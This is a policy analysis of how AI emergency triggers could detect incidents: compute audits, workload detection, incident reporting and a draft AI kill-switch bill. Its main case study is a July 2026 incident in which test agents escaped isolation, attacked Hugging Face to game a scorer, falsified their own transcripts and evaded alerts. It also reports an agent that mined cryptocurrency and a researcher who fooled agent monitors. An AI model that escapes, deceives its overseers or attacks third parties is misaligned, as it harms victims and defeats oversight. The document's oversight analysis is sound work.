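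A theft trigger would not cover openly released models, even those as dangerous as a stolen one, because nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download. If developers publish comparable models a few months after a theft, a severe response would delay the danger by only those few months. Open models also make matches harder to interpret, because many developers legitimately build on the same published weights. Two such models may share a fingerprint even though neither developer took anything from the other, so the institutes would have to compare both with their common ancestor before calling the match a theft.

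## Detecting large-scale compute use that no one has explained

Investigators usually have to find the machine a model runs on to confirm that the model has escaped or that a thief is running it. They could instead start with the machines and check whether the work declared by the owners accounts for all the computing the machines do. Unexplained compute is the amount by which observed use exceeds declared use, beyond measurement error. A trigger based on it could catch a secret training run before outsiders knew anything about the model.

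Inspectors can estimate how much compute a cluster has used from four quantities:

> compute used = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40% utilization, meaning they achieve 40% of their peak speed. They perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator declares only 8 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the work is unexplained, which is well beyond a measurement error of 5%.

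An escaped model using 16 of those chips at the same utilization would do only 0.16% as much work. The audit would miss it, because the 5% error is about 30 times larger. An unexplained-compute trigger is therefore suited to detecting secret training runs, not small escapes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its scope from the start to the use of thousands of chips for several months.

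Even an error of 5% is optimistic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much hidden work a chip could do without using more electricity than its declared work might plausibly need. The energy cost of an operation varies with the number format and the data, so the same electricity can pay for very different amounts of computing. On an Nvidia A100 chip, they hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity, and they calculated a worst case of 116%. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work.)

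The worst-case error fell to 5.9% only under several further restrictions, and inspectors cannot yet impose at least one of them. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, 5.9% would equal the full capacity of 590 chips. But the measurements cover single chips, and the error for a whole data center could be different.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can apply the formula only to chips they know about. A registry could track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner, using records from manufacturers, sellers and customs offices. Without one, outsiders know much more about who owns the chips than where they are. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15% of them. The 4.5 million chips without a known owner are enough for 450 clusters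 of 10,000 chips each.

Chips could also help prove their own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check in which a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometers away. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. But such checks generally report only whether a chip is inside an authorized region, as *5G CATS* (2026) notes, so they would not reveal an escaped model running on a chip inside that region.

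Large data centers are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and have cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Utilities and grid operators have records of that electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes comparing a data center's actual power use with the amount expected from its declared chips, which could reveal undeclared chips.

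Small clusters are much harder to detect through power monitoring. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that 2,000 chips draw 3.3 megawatts. At that rate, 10,000 chips would draw about 16.5 megawatts, and 16 chips only about 26 kilowatts. Roughly 235,000 sites in the United States, not counting data centers and cryptocurrency mines, could host a 16-chip cluster without it dominating their electricity use.

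*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000, outside its monitored facilities. Random inspections could still expose a large secret project spread across sites with such clusters. If the project used 130 clusters of 16 chips, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. An escaped model running on a single cluster would be much harder to find, because inspectors would have to visit 95% of the sites, or about 223,000, to have the same chance.

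*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, concludes that US authorities could not lawfully cut an escaped AI system's electricity fast enough to stop it. One of the five obstacles it identifies is physically locating the hardware the system is running on. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

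In the study's main scenario, a company rents space in a data center and runs an AI agent that breaks into hundreds of organizations. The agent gives the company falsified logs, so its staff see nothing wrong. A compute audit might not help, because the chips could all be registered, in the right place and doing roughly the declared amount of work. In two recent events described in the study, data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A utility's meter would not record electricity generated on site, so inspectors would need meters inside the facility.

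### Telling training from other work

An operator could still use a known cluster for work it has not declared. Cloud companies know who rented their chips and for how long, and can compare this with what the customer reported. But their billing records do not show what the chips were doing, and a customer can split a training run between several companies. If a developer owns its data center, there are no cloud company records to check its reports against.

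Logs kept by the chips would be more direct. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes meters inside each chip that record signs of activity such as clock cycles. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually give the smallest margins of error. But the operator physically controls the chips, and a rival state may not trust the company that made them.

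Researchers have therefore tried to infer what a chip is doing from its physical behavior. The main task is to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference.

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use.
- Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a chip's power draw with an external probe, so the readings did not pass through the operator's software.
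- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used an external probe, but first recorded the declared work and then flagged anything that looked different.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter for a whole data center. It looked for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results.

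| Study | Who would hold the readings | Result when nobody disguised the training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Operator or cloud company | 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models, including some disguised training; 3.06% false alarms |
| Gargiulo | Inspector | 97% accuracy on one chip |
| Kimpson | Inspector | At least 99.9% of five-second samples detected on one chip; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
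| Kimpson and colleagues | Inspector | At least 96% of five-minute samples detected in simulation; 1% false alarms |

Even these low false-alarm rates would produce many false alarms across thousands of chips or hundreds of daily samples. If inspectors put Kimpson's probe on each of 10,000 chips and the same rate held, they would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very rough because the rate comes from a single alarm. The simulated data center meter takes 288 five-minute samples a day, so at a 1% rate it would raise about three false alarms a day at each site.

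Inspectors can largely solve this problem by waiting for evidence to build up. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's samples from the simulated meter, they cut false alarms to roughly one site in a thousand per day. They still caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found, and in small-scale training that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed. Disguise was a bigger problem for Rahman and Tajdari's method, which fell to between 43% and 87% accuracy on the hardest cases. Their method also relies on hardware that stops operators from falsifying the readings.

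A correct alarm may still have an innocent cause. The data center meter detects a regular rhythm, which inference can also produce, for example when a developer runs a large batch of tests. In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle when idle time was left out of the recorded declaration. An operator that forgot to declare one routine activity could appear to be cheating constantly.

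*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many tasks and developers train it on the scored results. Generating the attempts is a form of inference and often accounts for about 70% of the total overhead, according to *Let It Flow* (2025). An operator could therefore describe most of a training run as inference. A trigger based on total unexplained compute avoids this dispute because it covers both training and inference.

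### When AI agents use compute without permission

*Let It Flow*, a paper from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, also documents a case in which an AI agent diverted compute. The team was training an agent called ROME when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning across several runs.

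The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. The agent had used some of the team's chips for mining and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The team says neither was in the task instructions.

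Fortune (2026) reported in late March that a Chinese agent had mined cryptocurrency the previous week "with no explanation offered". But the team's paper is dated December 2025 and explains the behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning. All the evidence comes from the team's own systems, though, so outsiders could not easily rule out that an employee did the mining and used the agent's runs as cover.

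The firewall flagged unusual traffic, and detailed logs connected it to the agent. Compute accounting played no part in the discovery. The team does not report how much computing power the mining used, but a small diversion would have been within the measurement error.

METR, the independent evaluator, examined whether agents inside leading AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarizes the findings, agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

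This is a judgment about what agents could do, not a count of unauthorized jobs. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, though agents routinely overstepped limits or deceived people to complete hard tasks. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The finding also depends on someone starting an investigation. A METR researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its agent monitors with modest effort. Monitors with access to the researcher's notes as well would have detected this almost immediately, which suggests that records of an agent's reasoning may be more useful than its activity logs alone. An unexplained-compute trigger could at least oblige a company to investigate.

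### Innocent explanations and who could rule them out

Most discrepancies will probably have ordinary causes. Each cause leaves different records, often with different people.

| Explanation | Who could rule it out | What they would check |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty meter | The institutes | A second meter from another supplier |
| A mislabeled or undeclared job | The developer's engineers, with an inspector present | Job records, and a repeat of part of the work |
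| An unreported cloud customer | The cloud company | Rental and identity records |
| Employee misuse, such as private mining | The developer's security staff | Account logs, building access and interviews |
| An outside intruder | The security staff and network provider | Login records and outbound traffic |
| Classified government work | The government concerned | Secret contracts and job records |

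Even after all these checks, the institutes might not know whether a person or an AI agent was responsible.

The developer holds much of this evidence and would prefer the least embarrassing explanation. For instance, it might blame a labeling error for an unauthorized training run. To make this harder, an agreement could require developers to deposit a hash of their job records with the institutes every day. A developer could then explain a discrepancy only with records that existed before anyone asked about it.

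Classified work is the hardest explanation to check, because the government offering it also controls the evidence. A state may have good reasons for secrecy. Details of a military project's computing could reveal the project's size and timing, and inspectors with access to the chips might steal the models running on them. But a state could give the same reasons to hide a training run that broke the agreement, and its rivals could not tell the difference.

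Baker and colleagues suggest ways to limit what an inspection reveals. For example, automated tests could run on a small computer cluster that both sides had physically secured, and report only whether the work complied with the rules. A state might accept this for commercial models but refuse it for intelligence work.

An agreement could also let each state reserve a fixed amount of compute for classified work at named sites. The state would have to declare the reserve before any discrepancy arose, and could not enlarge it afterwards to cover one. It could still attribute unexplained compute use to classified work, but only up to the size of the reserve. A reserve of 1,000 chips at 40% utilization could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP a month, and would exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP in the opening example within a year.

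### A deadline for an explanation

A discrepancy alone is too weak to justify a severe response, but waiting for proof of its cause would let an operator delay indefinitely. A two-stage trigger could deal with both problems:

> If measured compute use at a registered site exceeds declared use by more than the agreed margin, the operator has 72 hours to explain the difference. If two of three certifying institutes cannot confirm an explanation by then, the operator suspends large training runs at that site until they can.

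Once the discrepancy is found, the operator has a limited time to explain it, and the trigger is met if it fails to do so. The institutes do not have to prove that anyone trained a secret model or lost control of an agent. An operator that says nothing or refuses access to its records meets the trigger. Baker and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may presume that a state is hiding a violation if it refuses to cooperate. They add that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

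The response is narrower than the 14-day suspension in the sample clause. It stops one operator's training at one site, and an honest operator can end it by producing the right records, so there is less to gain from disputing a finding. But for a government protecting a secret program, explaining the compute use may be more damaging than the suspension. It might accept the suspension and stay silent, which would stop the declared training runs but not necessarily the secret work.

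A cheater could also use the 72 hours before the deadline to perform another 10²⁴ FLOP on the 10,000 chips in the opening example. A shorter deadline would reduce that computation but catch more honest operators who need time to find the cause. The ROME team's first theories, for example, were wrong, and it found the real cause only after the alerts had recurred. An operator in that position could reasonably answer "we don't know yet". The institutes could extend the deadline if the operator admitted inspectors, preserved its records and stopped the unexplained jobs.

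An agent that can falsify its activity logs, like the one in the Brown scenario, might also create a plausible job record to account for the extra compute. The institutes could check the explanation against separate power meters and network records kept by another company.

False alarms would be less damaging than under a trigger that stopped training immediately, but each would still take staff time. Drafters could require the discrepancy to last a full day before the clock started, and set the margin by testing the meters at each site. A 5% margin might be reasonable where inspectors had several kinds of evidence, but with only a power meter it would produce constant arguments about measurement error.

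The clause does not cover unregistered sites, which have no declaration to compare with the measurements and perhaps no known operator to question. An agreement could treat any large unregistered cluster as a discrepancy and give the host state 72 hours to identify the owner and admit inspectors.

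## Evidence held by developers: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A deadline for explaining unusual activity helps only if the operator can find the explanation in its own records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had records of the attack, but OpenAI had the records that showed whose agents were responsible. OpenAI took about a week to find the explanation in its records.

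The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| By May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | One OpenAI team notices some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
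| July 5 | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal software service | OpenAI's responders take the service offline and rebuild it |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again, a day after tests resume | OpenAI's report mentions no alert |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the attack but does not know its source |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public learns of an AI attacker of unknown origin |
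| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | Neither company has made the connection |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The companies compare stolen credentials | Both realize that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

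OpenAI had much of the evidence early, but it was spread among different people. The staff who handled the June 27 alert knew that agents were using the internal software service as an improvised message board. When responders found the more serious compromise of the same service eight days later, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

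This would be a problem for any trigger that starts a clock when a developer "discovers" an incident. OpenAI could argue that it discovered this one on July 20, while a critic could argue for July 5, June 27 or even May. The 24-hour reporting deadline in the health regulations has the same weakness. Drafters could start the clock at the first automated alert, which has a definite time, but most alerts are probably harmless.

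The incident would not have triggered the sample clause. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI does not describe any model's weights leaving its own systems. The institutes would therefore have found no frontier model on hardware its developer did not control.

### Where the accounts differ

According to the technical report, the alert on July 19 concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and it came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI's first announcement was less specific. It said that the company's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026), which a reader could easily take to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face.

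OpenAI made the connection the next day, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

Accounts of the FBI's part also differ. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to "law enforcement agencies". According to a Reuters story carried in Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before hearing about the agents from OpenAI. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation, and the FBI declined to comment.

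Paganini (2026) wrote in a Security Affairs summary of the Reuters story that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement", which could suggest that the FBI identified the culprit. Reuters had reported only that the FBI became involved before OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI attributes the discovery to its own alert and the matching credentials.

OpenAI's spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them. Nobody can check a denial like that, because it does not commit the company to any particular fact. An agreement could require a party that disputes a finding to name the statement it considers false and produce the record that contradicts it.

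OpenAI also changed its description of the model that did most of the hacking. On July 21 it called the model a "pre-release model", and a week later it described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The second description may be more precise. But a trigger that covered only models intended for release would apply under the first description and not under the second.

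### Six days inside OpenAI

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the evidence.

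The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the signs in May and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's systems. Nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from July 7 or later. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

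OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their main evidence was the messages the agents sent one another and the transcripts of each agent's reasoning and actions.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
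|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285, which OpenAI had selected | Too uncertain for confident conclusions; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | The transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |

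The investigators changed their findings after their third visit, when they first learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The agents had found ways to make a transcript show a false result or a different command from the one they ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

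In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI denies that any manipulation it observed affected the logs its automated graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts conflict unless those graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, and neither report settles whether they do.

The agents could also have damaged other evidence. By July 19 they had administrator access to the systems that held their messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited any messages, but could not rule it out. Agents had obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, although OpenAI does not report that they used these credentials to hide anything.

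Many transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI to read them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents involved. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

The investigators could not run the research model behind the other 95% or so of the agents, because OpenAI had encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing how the model would behave in other situations.

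The investigators also acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with developers, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A certifier with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this.

OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, inviting them back twice to fix gaps they had identified, and handing over more than a thousand transcripts. But each step depended on OpenAI's consent, and it would have had a stronger reason to refuse if an adverse finding could have stopped its training.

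### What the investigators added

OpenAI's first announcement said the attack was an attempt to steal the answers to the hacking test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. However, the agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

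The investigators found that about 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

OpenAI attributes the behavior to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, long running times, and messages that drew other agents in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also stresses that the agents lacked the safeguards in its public products. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software setup from those products reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

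That result should reassure OpenAI's customers, but it is less relevant to an emergency trigger. Developers remove product safeguards to measure what a model can do, so the riskiest activity may happen without them.

### Security failure, cheating or loss of control

The parties agree on most of the facts but describe the incident differently. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", which emphasizes repairing software and isolating tests better. Its technical report also discusses reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend), which suggests changing the tests and the training. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

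Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She told Axios that relying on stronger test environments alone is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for weaknesses. She wants minimum standards that apply to every developer.

These descriptions are compatible. Weak isolation let the agents out, and the test gave them a reason to cheat. The case for calling the incident a loss of control is that hundreds of agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI knowing. The case against is that the agents were pursuing a narrow goal, Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI could still stop them and began stopping the tests within six hours of the July 19 alert.

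A certifier asked to choose between these labels would be taking a side in the dispute. The certifier could more easily rule on whether an AI system had entered another organization's computers without permission, which both companies had accepted by July 21. OpenAI responded without settling on a label. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the main model, and a month later it was still delaying its next release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI chose these measures itself and could end them at any time.

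### How two other organizations found incidents

The UK AI Security Institute found a problem much sooner in its own tests, the ones in which an agent pressured a stranger to accept malicious code. According to an August 4 statement by OpenAI (2026), the tests began on July 25, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. The institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's models, and told OpenAI on August 3.

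The institute also had something to lose, because it had let the agents use the internet without telling them what they could do there, and it named this as a possible cause. But it had no model to sell and no training run to protect. Both organizations had received an automated warning. The clearest difference is that the institute stopped its tests after the first warning, whereas OpenAI's staff let theirs continue on June 27. Two cases are too few to show that public bodies generally act faster.

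If certifiers ran the most dangerous tests themselves, they would hold the logs from the start. But they would also be responsible for any accident, which would give them their own reason to play down what happened.

Anthropic searched its own records for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The cause was the kind of configuration error described earlier. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

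The victim of such an attack may have records of it but no reason to connect them with an AI developer. Hugging Face at least recognized that its attacker was an AI system.

A search like Anthropic's finds only what its designers look for. It found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but outsiders without the transcripts cannot tell how many it missed.

Anthropic has also built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when the classifier flags an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. On-call staff therefore don't have to decide whether to stop the test, though Anthropic still decides what counts as an escape attempt.

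### Preserving evidence

On August 4, a group of 15 State Attorneys General (2026), led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), asked OpenAI to preserve all material related to the incident. They also asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them safely.

The request came two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. By then, OpenAI had rebuilt the compromised service and wiped several affected machines. Removing intruders quickly was reasonable, and OpenAI says it kept the storage of the service it took offline on July 5. But Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and had to take OpenAI's word that they weren't missing any critical steps between June 26 and July 6.

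A duty to preserve evidence should therefore begin when staff first confirm unauthorized activity, and it should require them to copy a machine before cleaning it. If an attack is still spreading, they may have to disconnect the machine first and copy it later.

Developers could also send the certifying institutes a hash of each day's logs, as proposed earlier for job records. This would expose any later changes by staff or agents, but not the falsified entries in the 96 transcripts, which were already false when the system recorded them. To catch those, investigators would need to compare the transcripts with separate records that the agents could not alter, such as network traffic logs.

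### Standing access for auditors

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considers necessary, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved. METR also wants researchers to be able to search the training data for earlier examples of the same behavior.

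Auditors who already had such access would not have waited 17 days for a nearly complete set of transcripts, and they could have followed the evidence back to May. But auditors present on June 27 would have seen the same alert as OpenAI's staff, and they might also have let the test continue. Access therefore needs to come with a rule about which alerts stop a test.

OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for severe alerts. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed it as severe. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders would need standing access to check whether staff follow the rule.

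Auditors would also need an AI model they could rely on. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the material, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI's investigators needed the company to turn off similar filters. Auditors could avoid depending on a developer to lift its filters by keeping open-weight models ready and checking important conclusions with more than one, although those models may be weaker than the system under investigation.

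A thorough investigation is slow, even with full access. Wijk and colleagues published 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and METR expects fuller investigations to take weeks or months. Certifiers could rule on whose agents entered whose computers before they rule on the agents' motives.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Unnamed insiders revealed some important evidence before OpenAI did. Within a week of the disclosure, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that an agent had left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's constraints. Reuters could not tell whether the notes were connected to the attack. OpenAI first described the message board publicly on August 5, at a security conference, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

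The attorneys general asked OpenAI not to punish employees who report unlawful or harmful activities. This protection helps only when employees recognize that what they have seen is unlawful or harmful. The staff who handled the June 27 alert did not think they needed to stop the test, so they would have had little reason to call a regulator.

In late August, Alabama issued a subpoena covering other incidents in which OpenAI's models broke into computers or used credentials they had found, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Unlike the outside investigators, the state did not need OpenAI to agree to its questions. But the subpoena relies on a consumer protection law, and an elected official who investigates a company may have political interests.

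Gizmodo (2026) reports that the subpoena also covers the names of anyone who raised concerns about the training before the incident. Those people could be valuable witnesses, but other employees may become less willing to raise concerns if they expect the state to demand their names. An agreement could instead let employees report to the institutes confidentially, and the institutes could then use their own right of access to find the records.

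### Evidence from victims

Hugging Face provided the evidence that OpenAI could least control. It had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and it disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. But Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker was using, and suggested it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. The companies could identify the source only by comparing their records.

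The matching credentials also discouraged denial. In the earlier inequality, the chance of exposure, p, was high because another company had the same evidence. The harm from admitting responsibility, N, was probably moderate. OpenAI was preparing for a possible public share offering and could expect investigations, but no rule required it to stop training. If a severe response were mandatory, a developer would have more reason to delay the comparison.

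Drafters could make the comparison compulsory and keep the response narrow:

> If an organization reports an intrusion that appears to involve an AI agent, each frontier developer compares the intruder's accounts and addresses with its own records and reports any match to the certifying institutes within 48 hours. A developer that finds a match stops the agents involved and preserves their records.

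If a two-day deadline had run from Hugging Face's public disclosure on July 16, OpenAI would have had to answer by July 18, two days before it made the connection. If Hugging Face had reported the attack confidentially on July 13, the deadline would have been July 15. An answer by either date might have prevented the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Two days seems achievable, since OpenAI found the link about a day after it began investigating that attack.

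A developer could still falsely report that it had found no match. This would be a considerable risk, because the developer could not know everything in the victim's records, which might later prove the report false. An honest developer could also miss a match if its agents had used other people's accounts, as some of OpenAI's did.

The clause would need to set a minimum severity, or developers would spend their time tracing every suspicious login. But a higher minimum would exclude small intrusions that might be early signs of a larger one. The clause would also fail when criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, because no frontier developer would have a record of the attack.

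## Triggers in laws, bills and national emergency plans

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its tests in July 2026. Two days after the company disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the US government order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds of "covered incident":

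- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

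The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether one of these incidents has happened, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary may then order action "proportionate" to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, and officials check that it has obeyed.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Neither step suspends the order, so a company gains less by disputing it.

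Other parts of the bill would make a finding easier to contest or avoid. The bill says only that the Secretary "may" act, so an administration that wanted to protect a company could stay silent, as the State Department did over Egypt's coup. The Secretary also belongs to the president's cabinet, which may have its own stake in the finding. Congress would receive a report on each order, but the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so outside scientists might never see the evidence.

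The fine for defying an order is at most $20 million a day. A developer that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than the fine each day, so it might find it cheaper to pay it than to shut the model down. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in January, when he joins the Democratic leadership in the House.

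### Would the bill have covered the July 2026 incident?

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or pushing it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a hacking test, and OpenAI's agents were still trying to score well on that test when they broke in, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. Even if the test was not red-teaming, it consisted of set tasks, which sounds like "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

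The government could answer with the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires "a controlled environment" and a simulation of real-world conditions. Agents on another company's servers had left the controlled environment, and those servers were not simulated. "Other structured testing" presumably requires a controlled environment too, since otherwise a developer could run an uncontrolled test and call it something else.

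The government's reading makes better sense of the definition. But OpenAI's is plausible enough to argue in court, and the Secretary would have to choose between them during the emergency.

Even without the exclusion, the bill would cover a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, these conditions would exempt OpenAI's unreleased research model, which most of the agents ran on. The revenue test would also exempt a new flagship model until the year after it went on sale, although the Secretary could change the definition by rule.

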